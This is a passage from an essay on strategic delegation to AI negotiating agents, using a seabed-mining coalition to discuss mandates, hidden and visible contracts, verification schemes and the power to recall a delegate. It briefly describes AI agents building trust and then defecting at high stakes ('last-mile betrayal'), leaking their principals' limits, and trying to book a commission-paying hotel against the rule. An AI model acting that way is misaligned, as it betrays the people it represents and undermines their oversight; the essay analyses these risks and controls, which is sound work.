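The same resources can also be worth far more under one set of values than another. In an example from Forethought's essay on early agreements, Ava thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a certain moral theory is correct. If it is, each unit of resources does 100 times as much good as it otherwise would. She expects to have 50 units either way. If a unit is normally worth 1, her holdings have an expected value of 545, of which 500 comes from the unlikely case. A claim that gives her the same amount in both cases therefore puts 90 percent of her expected units in the case where each does much less good.

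Ava can improve on this by trading with Ben, who values resources equally whether or not the theory is correct. He agrees to give her all 50 of his units if it is correct, in return for 6 of hers if it isn't. His expected holdings rise from 50 to 50.4 units, while the expected value of hers rises from 545 to about 1,040. She cannot do much better with a single partner, because Ben has only 50 units to trade.

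An undecided principal could make a similar trade that depends on its own conclusions, asking for a larger share if it decides that resources matter a great deal. But it could then profit by claiming to have reached that conclusion when it had not. Forethought suggests that two parties to a moral wager could appoint an advanced AI system as the judge. They would agree on the model, the date and the wording of the question, and cancel the deal if the model could not decide. This might work for a question about which moral theory is correct, but it is less suited to finding out what a coalition of governments sincerely believes.

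The factor of 100 also makes sense only if Ava can compare the two cases on a single scale. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that some choices have no such scale, and uses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a student who must either join the Free French or stay with his mother. The student thinks neither option is better. The options aren't equally good either, because then a small improvement to one would settle the matter, and it doesn't. Philosophers call such options incommensurable.

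According to Wang, AI agents designed as optimizers cannot recognize this situation. One common design adds up the objectives using fixed weights, so it always produces a ranking. Another lists the options in which no objective can improve without another getting worse. Options on that list may be equally good, incommensurable, or clearly different in value. If the coalition gives such an agent a best-guess mandate, somebody has to choose an exchange rate between metal and ecosystem, and the agent will apply that rate even where the coalition would have hesitated.

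The agent could bring back a list of deals and let the coalition choose. Wang describes researchers who did this for allocating donated livers. They simulated hundreds of rules, identified those that no other rule beat in every respect, and left the final choice to policymakers. Such a list is useful advice, but it gives no leverage over a rival because the delegate has not refused anything.

Setting separate minimums for metal and ecosystem avoids some of these comparisons, because the coalition has to say how much of each it needs but not how much of one would make up for losing the other. It still has to decide which goods to list, and the delegate will freely concede any good that nobody thought to include. A principal choosing a general claim should therefore identify the conclusions about its values that the claim would serve worst, and ask whether it could repair the damage if it later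 reached them.

### How much to leave open

The coalition need not fix everything. Economists have a well-developed theory of how much freedom to give a delegate, which Bengt Holmström set out in *On The Theory of Delegation* and later work. *A Model of Delegated Project Choice* (Armstrong and Vickers, 2008) describes his model as one in which the best decision depends on circumstances that only the delegate can observe. The delegate's preferences differ somewhat from the principal's, and the principal cannot tie the delegate's pay to its decisions. The principal can only announce which decisions it will permit, and the delegate then picks its favourite of these.

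Suppose the best decision for the principal is a number θ, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the delegate always prefers a number 0.2 higher. The principal's loss is the square of the error. If the delegate is free to choose, the error is always 0.2 and the loss is 0.04. If the principal fixes the decision at 0.5 in advance, the average loss is about 0.083. The principal does best by letting the delegate choose anything up to 0.8, which reduces the average loss to about 0.029. This cap limits the delegate only when θ is above 0.6, and θ averages 0.8 in that range.

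More generally, if the delegate's bias is b, the best cap is 1 − b. A delegate with a bias of 0.5 or more gets no freedom. Below that, a delegate with a smaller bias gets more freedom, a pattern economists call the ally principle. The principle does not always hold. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) shows that a single permitted range is best when the two sides' preferences are sufficiently aligned. Armstrong and Vickers note that when some other set of permitted choices is best, a better-aligned delegate may get less freedom.

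This theory assumes that the principal knows what it wants and lacks only facts. It applies where the coalition's delegate knows more than the coalition about the nodules or the rival's finances. But the delegate does not know better than the coalition what the coalition should value, so letting the delegate decide that question would not put any extra knowledge to use.

A fixed objective may even stop the delegate from using the facts it has. Hu and Lei (2022), in *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation*, consider a delegate whose preferences don't depend on the circumstances. An AI agent that always seeks as much metal as possible will choose the top of any permitted range, whatever its surveys have found. Hu and Lei's solution is to let the delegate make a proposal that the principal can accept or reject in favour of some outside option. But this would let the coalition give way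 again, which is what it sent a delegate to prevent.

The coalition itself will learn more about its values later. *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2005) studies a similar problem in household saving. A person will later learn how urgently they need to spend, but will also be tempted to spend too much. They can restrict their future choices in advance. The best restriction always leads to the same spending at every level of urgency above some threshold, as a minimum savings requirement does, and under some conditions that requirement alone is enough.

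If the temptation to spend is replaced with pressure to accept a bad deal, the result suggests that the coalition should commit now to minimum terms and leave its later self free to choose among better ones. How tight the restriction should be depends on how much the coalition expects to learn. One version of the model has two possible levels of urgency, and present spending matters twice as much at the higher level. If the future self gives later needs no more than half the weight that the present self would, the best plan removes the choice entirely. If the temptation is milder, the best plan leaves some choice.

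The analogy has limits. The model used by Amador and colleagues includes no rival, and the present self in it trusts what its future self will learn about its needs and distrusts only its future self's self-control. A coalition may also fear reaching the wrong conclusion, perhaps because its rival has been supplying the arguments.

A principal without probabilities may do better with a rule that forbids some intermediate decisions. In the model of He and colleagues, a principal that must announce one fixed set of permitted decisions does best to give the delegate complete freedom if the delegate's bias is at most 0.5, and none if it is larger. Drawing the permitted set at random can improve on both. With a bias of 0.5, the best fixed rule has a worst-case loss of 1/4. The principal can reduce this to 3/16 by fixing the decision at 1/4 one third of the time and otherwise letting the delegate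 choose any decision from 1/2 to 1. The best rule overall has a default decision, a forbidden gap just above it, and then a permitted range whose limits the principal draws at random.

A delegate that may walk away or sign a good deal, but not a mediocre one, has a similar gap in its options. He and colleagues also show that their rule remains the best when the principal knows only the delegate's largest possible bias. A coalition that knows roughly how far its values might move from the mandate is in a close position to this. But the model requires the bias always to be in the same direction, and a coalition may not know which way its values will move.

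The theory so far addresses how much of an agreement to leave open, but not which terms. *Agreeing Now to Agree Later* (Hart and Moore, 2004) examines contracts that rule out some outcomes and leave the rest for later negotiation. A concert promoter and a pianist might fix the fee a year ahead and choose the music closer to the concert. Leaving more open makes the eventual choice more likely to suit the circumstances, but it also gives the parties more to bargain over later.

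In one numerical example, a buyer values a good at 20, and supplying it will cost the seller either 10 or 16, with equal probability. If the contract fixes the price at 10, they trade only when the cost is low, and the buyer gains 5 on average. If the contract allows any price from 10 to 16, they always trade, and their total average gain rises from 5 to 7. But the buyer's average gain falls to 4.5, because the seller bargains the price up to 15 even when its cost is low. A buyer that must first spend 4.8 to make use of the good therefore needs the fixed price, since it would lose money on average under the flexible one.

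Hart and Moore conclude that fixing the price is generally more important than fixing the quality, because the parties' interests are directly opposed on price and partly shared on quality. By the same principle, the coalition could have its delegate settle how much of the zone each side gets, and leave open which areas those are and what each side does with them. A rival gains most from an opponent's indecision about the size of the shares, while further reflection on the choice of areas could help both sides, as it helped the arborist and the baker with their orange.

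The delegate will still need some room to bargain over the shares. *Delegated Contracting* (Thereze and Vaidya, 2025) studies an organization that buys from a supplier through a department that likes to spend. The best rule caps the department's expected spending and otherwise leaves it free. Under further assumptions, the organization can just publish the highest acceptable price for each quantity. The coalition could likewise list the least compensation it would accept for each amount of seabed it gave up. Such a schedule can be better than a separate limit on every term. *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (2022) finds that a principal who delegates two decisions together can sometimes allow useful trade-offs that separate caps would prevent.

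### When an imperfect mandate is good enough

Whichever mandate the coalition chooses, the delegate's aims will probably differ somewhat from the coalition's. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) ask when it is rational to delegate decisions to such an AI system. Their answer depends on how accurate the system's beliefs are, how closely its values match the principal's, and which choices it has access to (its reach).

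Delegating every possible decision requires nearly perfect alignment. If the principal learned exactly what the delegate believes and values, it would have to end up agreeing with the delegate's ranking of any two options. An undecided principal could hardly expect this of a delegate that works from a guess about the principal's values. Delegating a particular kind of decision requires much less, because the delegate only has to do better on average than the principal would.

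In one example, Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8, with equal probability. If she decides for herself, she always opens it and gains 2 on average. She could instead let Bob decide after he learns one value that the box does not contain. If he wanted what Alice wants, this information would raise her average to about 2.33. But he gets either 4 more than Alice from opening the box or 3 less, so he sometimes opens it when she wouldn't, given the same information, and sometimes leaves it closed when she would open it. Delegating to him gives her only about 1.92 on average, so she should decide for herself.

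Access to more options can change whom it is best to send. In another example, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and values, but she has access to three boxes and he has access to five, including the two best. The average gain per box is about 0.67 for her and 1.9 for him. She would do better to send Bob, even if he kept some of the difference.

In bargaining, a delegate's alignment and reach are connected, although Herrmann and colleagues treat them as separate factors. The rival makes better offers to a delegate that it knows will refuse poor ones, so the delegate's reach comes partly from having different aims from the principal. In the two-good example, the delegate fixed on A may be pursuing the wrong good, but at p = 0.5 the principal still does better with it than with no delegate, because it can get 0.8 of A when the principal could get only 0.3.

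Greater reach can also make things worse. Herrmann and colleagues mention that an AI system might bring about high-stakes automated negotiations that a person would not have faced. Their test also requires the principal to judge results by its own values, and the coalition can do this for some decisions before others. Its members may already agree on how to share revenue from a mined area while still disagreeing about whether anyone should mine there. The coalition could safely delegate the first question well before the second.

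### Deals that will not wait

The coalition could avoid many of these difficulties by finishing its deliberations before signing anything. Forethought's essay argues that waiting can be a mistake, because some deals are possible only while both sides are uncertain about the future. For example, nobody will insure a house against lightning damage that has already happened.

The essay's two great powers are competing for 10,000 units, and the loser will be left with 1. On a logarithmic scale (base 10), winning is worth 4 and losing is worth 0, so a power with probability p of winning values the gamble as much as a guaranteed

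10^(4p)

units. At even odds this is 100 for each power, so they need only 200 units between them to be as well off as they would be without a deal. The deal therefore creates a surplus of 9,800, which shrinks as the outcome becomes clearer.

| Stronger side's chance of winning | Surplus from a deal | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9,800 | 98% |
| 90% | 6,016 | 60% |
| 95% | 3,688 | 37% |
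| 99% | 879 | 9% |

The powers cannot expect to gain by waiting for better odds. If both reason correctly from the same evidence, their best estimate of tomorrow's odds is today's odds. The surplus grows less when the odds move towards even than it shrinks when they move the same distance away, so the expected surplus falls over time. The stronger side may still want to hold out, because its position outside the deal can improve. But the weaker side can offer it a larger share to sign now, which can leave both better off than waiting.

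Similar deals are possible when the parties are uncertain how much there will be to share. Suppose Annie and Bob will each have either 100 units or 10, and Annie doesn't mind risk but Bob does. Bob could promise Annie 30 units if resources are plentiful, and she could promise him 8 if they are scarce. Both would prefer this to no deal, but once they knew which case they were in, one of them would refuse.

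These arguments concern uncertainty about events, but an undecided principal may also not know how it will come to value resources. This hardly matters at even odds, because a principal that accepts an even split loses almost nothing even if it ends up valuing every unit equally. For a power with a 90 percent chance of winning, however, the gamble is worth about 4,000 units on the logarithmic view and 9,000 if every unit counts equally. An even split would be a good deal in the first case and a very bad one in the second, and the power has not yet settled which way it values resources. An undecided principal can therefore sign an even split most safely when the odds are even.

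Forethought takes seriously the objection that people would be making enormous decisions before they were wise enough. Besides the ordinary risk of losing a wager, they might later see that their reasoning was poor even given what they knew. For example, someone might sell a claim to future resources and only later realize how much good they could have done with it. Some people would also understand such claims better than others. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth, and most people quickly sold them for very little to a small group of insiders.

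Enforcement is another difficulty. A power that becomes confident of winning everything has a strong reason to break the agreement, and sanctions would not deter it. Forethought suggests that the powers could grow at the same pace, so that each could punish small violations, or could jointly build an AI-controlled force to enforce the deal, but it is unsure whether either would work. Courts can enforce private agreements, but they often refuse to enforce promises of future income. Forethought is most hopeful about deals between great powers, though it also considers them the hardest to arrange.

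It proposes several safeguards. Society could require people to show that they understand a deal before they sign it. Parties could agree to cancel the deal if a future AI model judged that one of them had seriously misjudged the terms, given what that party could have known at the time. This is hard because the judge has to separate a real mistake from regret at having lost. Agreements could also cover only the next 20 years or so, or settle who owns resources without settling how the owners will use them. The last restriction would let an undecided principal claim resources now and decide later what to do with them.

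The essay also suggests limiting how much anyone can stake, perhaps to 10 percent of their future resources. This limit is meant for individuals, but it can also be applied to the great-power example. Suppose each power promises to pool a tenth of whatever it ends up with, and they split the pool equally. The winner would have about 9,500 units and the loser about 501. On the logarithmic view, with even odds of winning, each power's prospects would be worth about 2,180 guaranteed units, compared with 100 without a deal. Each could get a large part of the benefit of a full agreement while leaving nine tenths of its future resources uncommitted.

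## Whether the other side can see and believe the mandate

A mandate wins the coalition's delegate a larger share only if the rival changes its offer in response. Suppose the coalition gets nothing without a deal. It announces that its delegate will refuse anything below $0.60, but keeps the real instructions private. If the rival believes this and offers $0.60, a delegate with ordinary instructions would accept that too. If the rival offers only $0.30, a delegate with ordinary instructions accepts it, while one with tough instructions refuses and gets nothing. So whatever the rival offers, the coalition does at least as well by announcing a tough mandate and issuing an ordinary one as it would by issuing the tough one. The rival can work this out, so it has little reason to believe the announcement.

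### Hidden contracts

Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, turned this suspicion into a general result. In a Nash equilibrium, no player could gain by changing only their own strategy. Katz argued that contracts the other side cannot see do not change a game's Nash equilibrium outcomes, as long as two conditions hold and everyone knows that they hold. The first is that some contract solves the usual problems between a principal and its agent, such as getting the agent to work hard. The second is that the principal and agent have the same preferences over income and effort.

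Koçkesen and Ok (2002), in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, explain that a rival cannot adjust its behaviour to a contract it cannot see, so the principal takes that behaviour as given and writes a contract that makes the delegate respond to it as the principal would want. In a simultaneous-move game with only one Nash equilibrium, a hidden contract does not change the outcome.

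Katz expected the conditions to fail in most real cases. A principal may include terms only to motivate its agent or to share risk with it, and those terms may make the agent bargain harder as a side effect. The rival can believe these terms exist because the principal had its own reasons for writing them. A principal that sets an AI delegate's objective directly has fewer such reasons, so a hidden mandate may influence the rival even less when the delegate is an AI than when it is human.

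Visible contracts are far more powerful than hidden ones. *Observable Contracts* (Fershtman, Judd and Kalai, 1991) studies games in which players act through agents whose contracts everyone knows. It shows that any Pareto optimal outcome, meaning one where no player can do better without another doing worse, can become the only equilibrium of the delegation game. Two competing firms could use such contracts to reach an outcome that neither could sustain by playing for itself.

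### What a delegate's presence reveals

Katz's result leaves hidden contracts more room to affect the outcome when one side moves first. In Koçkesen and Ok's example, a proposer makes either a low offer, which gives the proposer $5 and the responder $1, or a high offer, which reverses those amounts. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder that plays for itself will accept the low offer, so the proposer makes it.

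The responder now hires a delegate, at a total cost below $4. A tough contract pays the delegate for refusing a low offer or accepting a high one, and a weak contract pays it for accepting either. The proposer can see that it faces a delegate but cannot see the contract. If the proposer thinks the contract is tough with probability q, a low offer earns it 5(1 − q) on average and a high offer earns it 1, so it should make the high offer when q is at least 4/5.

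There are two kinds of equilibrium. In one, the responder plays for itself, because the proposer would probably take any delegate to be a weak one and offer it little. In the other, the responder hires a delegate who is probably tough, and the proposer makes the high offer. The responder then gains nothing by secretly switching to the weak contract, since it already has the high offer and its threat is never tested. The opening argument against hidden mandates is therefore less decisive when the rival moves first. But if the proposer sometimes made a low offer, the responder would do better with the weak contract.

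Koçkesen and Ok argue that only the outcome with a delegate is reasonable. A responder gains nothing by paying for a weak delegate, because it could accept the low offer itself for free. A proposer that meets a delegate should therefore infer that the contract is tough. They prove a general version for games in which the players take turns and see each other's moves. Suppose such a game has a Nash equilibrium in which the other side behaves sensibly at every point and the principal gets more than it would by playing for itself. Then, if delegation is cheap enough, the principal will hire a delegate and gain from it. For example, when one firm sets its output before another, the second firm gains by delegating and the first doesn't. Their result assumes that the principal and delegate cannot cheaply renegotiate the contract once play has begun.

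*Unobservable contracts as precommitments* (Koçkesen, 2007) considers games in which both players sign hidden contracts. These contracts can produce any Nash equilibrium outcome of the original game that gives both players more than they could guarantee themselves, so they can help the players cooperate as well as compete. But they cannot produce outcomes that were not Nash equilibria of the original game.

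The seabed coalition would have trouble relying on this inference. The proposer in the example concludes that the contract is tough because it sees no other reason to pay for a delegate. But an AI delegate may cost very little, and the coalition's members are still arguing, which is an innocent reason to send one. The rival could reasonably put the chance of a tough mandate well below four in five.

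In *Unobserved Delegation*, Fershtman and Kalai (1997) find that the benefit of hidden delegation also depends on whether the game repeats, how likely the other side is to observe the contract, and whether the principal gives its delegate incentives or direct instructions. The firm that misdescribed its costs to its own software could gain without telling anyone because its game repeated, but the coalition expects to negotiate over the zone only once.

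### Seeing the commitment imperfectly

Theoretical results conflict on whether commitment helps when the other side can see it only imperfectly. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight noise in what the second mover sees can eliminate the advantage of committing first. If the second mover is already sure what the first has chosen, it treats any contrary signal as an error. The first mover can then change its choice without provoking a response, so the commitment has no effect.

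Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, showed that Bagwell's result depends on the players never randomizing. If they can randomize, his game also has an equilibrium that preserves almost all of the advantage when the noise is small. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* tested people on four versions of a similar game, varying the quality of the second mover's signal, and experienced players did not behave as Bagwell predicted.

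The cost of observing a commitment may be a more serious obstacle than noise. *The Fragility of Commitment* (Morgan and Vardy, 2013) shows that in many standard games, if the second mover must pay even a small amount to observe the commitment, the players get the same payoffs as if nobody could observe it. A second mover that is confident of what it would find has no reason to pay, and a first mover that expects nobody to look has no reason to keep its word. Checking an AI delegate takes computing power and expert time, so the coalition should cover as much of that expense as it can and give the rival something quick to check.

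### What an AI delegate could prove

Replacing a human envoy with an AI doesn't by itself make a mandate believable. *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, Leskelä's essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, surveys ways advanced AI systems might make credible commitments. One is strategic delegation. Its main weakness, Leskelä notes, is that the other side may find the delegate no easier to read than the principal if the two differ only in their goals and are equally complex.

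The coalition could start by signing the delegate's instructions and showing them to the other side. Tools for this already exist, mostly for shopping. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes several industry protocols, including one from Google in which users sign mandates authorizing their agents' payments, and one from Visa that lets merchants check which agent they are dealing with. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes a fuller version. A person signs a mandate that states which agent it covers, the parties the agent may deal with, the actions it may take, the actions that need fresh human approval, whether it may delegate further, and when its authority expires.

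A rival that sees the mandate learns what the agent may do and whether anyone else can be pressed for a concession. If a human must approve any lower price, the rival can press that human. Without such a clause, the rival has no one else to press, as in Schelling's example of a board of directors that cannot meet.

But a signature on one mandate is no evidence that it is the only one. The coalition could give its delegate a private side instruction, or send a second delegate with authority to accept less. Existing designs prevent only some of this. Under *Mandato* (2026), an agent that passes its authority to another agent can narrow that authority but never widen it. The delegate therefore can't appoint a deputy who may accept worse terms than it can, but the coalition can still sign a new and more generous mandate. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026)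 aims to provide evidence of which agent released a message and who approved the handover to that agent, but stresses that a signature cannot establish that the agent behaved well.

The coalition could deal with side instructions by restricting what the delegate can do. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) put an AI agent inside a sealed program called the Airlock. The parties first write their agreement in a formal language. The Airlock then carries out an action only if the agent supplies a correct mathematical proof that the action respects the agreement. Both parties use remote attestation, a hardware-backed check that works whoever owns the computer, to confirm which software is running.

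In their example, a family hires a travel agency's agent with a budget of €2,000 and a rule that it may book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. The agent tries to book a partner hotel that pays the agency a commission and has no recorded rating. The booking doesn't go through because the agent cannot prove that it follows the rule, even though the Airlock doesn't detect the conflict of interest. A secret instruction to favour that hotel would fail in the same way.

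A floor would be easy to write in such a system as a rule against any agreement that gives the coalition less than 60 percent of the zone. But the Airlock protects only what the parties place in its custody. In the example, it holds the family's passport, so the agent cannot send the document anywhere else. The coalition would have to hand over all of its power to sign a seabed agreement, because if it kept a second way to sign, the rival would wait for the coalition to use it. Giving up that power may be harder for a group of governments than any of the computing work.

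The parties must also trust the proof checker, the Airlock's software and its description of the outside world. *Proof of Execution* (2026), a related design, separates the risk that someone breaks the cryptography from the risk that the system fails because of how it is deployed. These are still research designs. Ciliberto and colleagues have published code and machine-checked proofs, but they develop their framework for one agent under one contract. Enforcement also cannot correct mistakes in the contract's terms.

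Strategic delegation faces a further difficulty. The Airlock can show that the delegate cannot accept less than 0.60, but not that the delegate values failure at 0.60. That valuation would win the coalition a larger share than the minimum alone.

### Goals, witnesses and reputation

To prove the objective itself, the coalition would have to let the rival look inside the delegate. Early writers on AI safety often imagined AI systems reading one another's source code, which could support agreements between them. Leskelä thinks this fits modern AI poorly, because developers mostly train capable systems in large, complex environments rather than designing how they think. Such systems may be hard to interpret, given that researchers still mostly don't understand the 302-neuron nervous system of a nematode worm. Even if the rival could interpret the delegate's past decisions, it might be unable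 to predict what the delegate would do in a particular negotiation. The delegate could also have made arrangements in the outside world before the inspection.

One remedy Leskelä suggests is to train a delegate for a single negotiation while the other side watches. The other side would then have evidence of how the delegate got its goals. But enforcing the deal afterwards would probably require a more general system, which would also be hard to interpret.

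If the rival cannot inspect the delegate, a third party might. Leskelä considers a central arbitrator, an AI with much more computing power than the parties, which would check whether they mean what they promise. This would take a lot of resources, and the arbitrator might not be able to read the parties either. A chain of trust would take fewer resources. If A and C cannot read each other, but B has the same design as A and a long history with C, B can vouch for each to the other. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) proposes dividing the job among several independent authorities, each vouching for one fact about one specific act. For the coalition, one body might certify the delegate's instructions and another that no second delegate exists. The second certificate would be much harder to give, since the certifying body would need access to everything the coalition's governments do.

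Reputation requires no inspection, but it is weakest in high-stakes negotiations, where the coalition needs it most. When stakes rise over time, an AI has reason to be honest while they are low, whatever it plans to do later. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "last-mile betrayal" for an agent that builds up trust and then defects when the stakes are highest. A delegate's record of holding firm in a hundred small purchases therefore gives the rival little evidence of how it will act in a negotiation over an entire seabed.

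Simple automatic devices are easier to believe because there is less to understand. Leskelä's example is a Soviet system, presumably built during the Cold War, that could launch a nuclear retaliation on sensor readings alone. The Soviet government told outsiders little about it, so its enemy could not respond to the commitment. Simple devices also suit threats better than they suit complicated trade agreements.

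Leskelä expects that AI systems will generally find it easier to commit to cooperation than to threats, because verifying a commitment often requires the other side's help. Someone who will benefit from a promise has good reason to check it, but the target of a threat may refuse to look. A floor is closer to a threat, because the rival would prefer that it didn't exist and will examine the proof only if it fears losing the deal by ignoring it.

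### Proving what the delegate knows

*When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) models a seller and a buyer who each send software with a fixed mandate. The two programs estimate the product's value from different data. Xie separates proof of a program's information, such as what its data indicate the product is worth to the buyer, from proof of its execution, meaning that it followed the rule its principal committed to.

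Two reasonable mandates can fail to produce a deal even if they contain the same rule. Suppose each requires that the buyer keep 20 percent of the product's value. If the seller's software estimates that value at 110, it sets the price at 88. If the buyer's software estimates it at 100, it will pay no more than 80. There is no sale, though both programs followed the rule. Proof of the seller's data might help, but proof that its program followed the rule wouldn't, because the two sides disagree about the product's value.

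Conversely, a buyer may accept the seller's estimate but suspect that the program is ignoring its promised rule and charging as much as it can. Evidence about the data wouldn't remove that suspicion. For the coalition, a certified survey might justify demanding strict protection of the ecosystem, but it wouldn't show that the delegate would reject anything weaker. Certified instructions could show that it would, without showing that the demand was reasonable.

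Xie also finds that proof of execution can make both sides choose softer mandates. In a numerical example, the product is worth either 1 or 3. Without proof, the seller leaves its program free to aim for high prices, and the buyer protects itself by demanding 25 percent of the estimated value. With proof, the seller commits to a restrained price and the buyer demands only 5 percent. The seller's payoff rises from 0.854 to 1.099, before the cost of the proof. The buyer's surplus, net of the cost of using a strict mandate, rises from about 0.24 to 0.56.

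The example shows only that this can happen. With its other numbers held fixed, the buyer softens its mandate only if using the strict one costs between about 0.220 and 0.228, and Xie sets the cost at 0.223. Outside that range, proof would still restrain the seller but would not change the buyer's mandate.

The example also concerns a seller that proves its restraint, which the buyer welcomes. Xie notes that sellers may provide too little proof because they ignore what buyers would save on checking for themselves. They may also provide too much when the proof mainly gets buyers to accept higher prices. Proof of an artificially high floor seems to be excessive in this way, since it costs money to provide and mostly moves money from the rival to the coalition.

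### The price of showing a floor

A visible floor also lets the other side see how little it needs to offer. In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) measured this effect with SovereignNegotiation-Bench, a set of 1,764 simulated negotiations in which an AI agent bargains on a person's behalf over matters such as refunds, medical bills and second-hand sales. The agent knows the person's reservation value, the worst terms the person would accept. The opponent follows a fixed script. If the agent reveals this value, the opponent offers exactly that and won't move.

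Liu scored each deal from 0, for terms exactly at the person's limit, to 1, for the best terms a faithful agent could have reached. A careful agent that followed simple rules averaged 0.70, but its average fell to zero when Liu added a single sentence stating the limit. The opponent's script guarantees that drop, so the results from language models are more informative. Liu added a similar sentence to the first message from two small models, Gemma-4-E4B and Qwen3.5-4B. Where the model had not already given away its limit and the negotiation ended in a deal both with and without the sentence, the sentence lowered the score by 0.30 and 0.32, respectively.

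These figures are for an opponent that bargains very hard. Liu notes that current AI negotiators often fail to exploit a limit they know, so a real opponent might take less advantage. But the benchmark doesn't count limits that an agent reveals through its pattern of offers.

In Liu's tests the agent reveals the person's true limit, whereas in strategic delegation the principal proves a floor that it may have set artificially high. Whether proving the floor helps depends on how high it is and how the rival responds. Suppose the coalition would get 0.50 if its delegate revealed nothing. The figures below assume that the delegate values failure at the floor.

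| Floor that the delegate proves | Coalition's share if the rival splits the rest equally | Coalition's share if the rival offers exactly the floor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.80 |

A floor above 0.50 is worth proving whether the rival splits the rest or bargains hard, as long as the rival can meet it. Keeping it secret would be the worst choice, because the rival would offer 0.50 and the delegate would refuse. A floor below 0.50 is worth proving to a rival that splits the rest, but a hard bargainer would use it against the coalition.

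An undecided principal is especially likely to have a low floor, because it may set one only to protect itself against its worst mistakes. If the coalition thinks the intact seabed might turn out to be worth 0.40, it could forbid its delegate to accept less. A hard bargainer who saw this floor would offer 0.40. The coalition would then gain nothing from the deal if it later concluded that the seabed was worth 0.40, and would have given up 0.10 if it concluded that only the metal mattered. It should either keep such a floor private or set a higher one and prove it to the other side.

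The coalition could also reveal only part of the mandate. Xie suggests that a buyer could prove the highest price its software will pay without revealing how much it values the product. Similarly, the coalition could prove that its delegate will refuse anything below 0.60 without saying how it chose that figure.

This works only if the delegate doesn't disclose the rest, and many current models are poor at this. Liu tested 17 models with downloadable weights and found that they told the opponent their principal's limit in 2 to 80 percent of negotiations, depending on the model. All but one revealed the limit more often than they accepted a deal that broke it. When one opponent offered a $140 credit, the agent replied that its client would complain to the state unless the credit was at least $145. They settled at $145. For one model, Liu added a software check on binding actions, which removed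 nearly all unauthorized agreements but didn't reduce disclosures, because it didn't inspect messages. An Airlock that controlled only the delegate's signature wouldn't prevent disclosures either.

Disclosing more than the floor carries other risks. A rival with a copy of the delegate and its instructions could rehearse the negotiation many times to find a flaw to exploit. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that this is most likely when one side has the more capable AI. If the mandate is the coalition's best guess about its own values, disclosing it also shows the rival which way the members are leaning while they can still be persuaded. A rival that saw the delegate bargain hard for metal and concede the ecosystem would know which members to encourage.

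## Why the power to recall a delegate weakens it

The seabed coalition must write its delegate's mandate before it knows what it values, so it has good reason to keep the power to recall the delegate, that is, to stop, replace or re-instruct it. Its members could then correct the mandate if they later conclude that the delegate is defending the wrong thing. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) finds that people in multi-party negotiations prefer a mode that lets them override an AI system even when it outperforms them. In the pricing experiment in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), participants delegated more when they could override the algorithm.

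But a rival that knows about the power to recall can refuse the delegate's demand for 60 percent of the zone and wait for the coalition to step in and settle for less.

Suppose the rival expects an even split if the coalition recalls its delegate, and nothing if the talks fail for good. Accepting the delegate's demand of 0.60 leaves the rival 0.40. Refusing gives it 0.50 with probability q, the chance of a recall, so it should wait if 0.5q is more than 0.40, or q is above 80 percent. The higher the demand, the lower the chance of recall needed to make waiting worthwhile. The last column below assumes that the zone loses a fifth of its value while the rival waits.

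| Delegate's demand | Chance of recall above which the rival waits | The same, if waiting costs a fifth of the value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 80% | never waits |
| 0.70 | 60% | 75% |
| 0.80 | 40% | 50% |
| 0.90 | 20% | 25% |

On these figures, a modest demand can succeed even with a fairly high chance of recall. But that chance is fixed in the figures, and in practice the rival can raise it by refusing. A coalition that would rather have half the zone than nothing will recall its delegate once a refusal leaves it facing failure. If the rival is sure of this and loses nothing by waiting, it will refuse any demand above an even split.

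### One contract under three conditions

Gerratana and Koçkesen (2008), in *Delegation with Incomplete and Renegotiable Contracts*, examine the problem in a small game much like Koçkesen and Ok's. Here the rival makes an offer and the coalition accepts or refuses it. If accepted, a low offer gives the rival 2 and the coalition 1, while a high offer gives the rival 1 and the coalition 2. A refusal leaves both with nothing. If the coalition plays without a delegate, it gets the low offer.

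If the coalition instead hires a delegate under a tough contract that the rival can see and nobody can change, the rival makes the high offer. The coalition then gets 2, minus the delegate's normal fee.

Now suppose the coalition and its delegate can rewrite the contract at no cost after the offer arrives, when both know what it is. If the rival makes the low offer and the delegate refuses, as the contract requires, the two have nothing to share. If the delegate accepts, they have 1. They can always agree on a new contract that divides this gain, so the delegate accepts. The rival foresees this and makes the low offer, and the coalition gets no more than it would have got by itself. Showing the rival the original contract doesn't help, because the rival knows that the coalition and its delegate will rewrite it.

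Any commitment of this kind works by threatening something that the coalition and its delegate would both prefer not to do, so they will want to cancel the threat as soon as the rival tests it.

The commitment can survive renegotiation if the coalition sees whether its delegate accepted but not what the rival offered. In Gerratana and Koçkesen's example, the delegate keeps whatever the coalition's side of the deal is worth. The delegate pays the coalition 2 if the delegate accepts an offer and 0.5 if it refuses. For simplicity, its normal fee is zero. The delegate's payoffs are as follows.

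| | Delegate accepts | Delegate refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Low offer | 1 − 2 = −1 | 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 |
| High offer | 2 − 2 = 0 | 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 |

The delegate refuses a low offer and accepts a high one, so the rival makes the high offer and the coalition receives 2.

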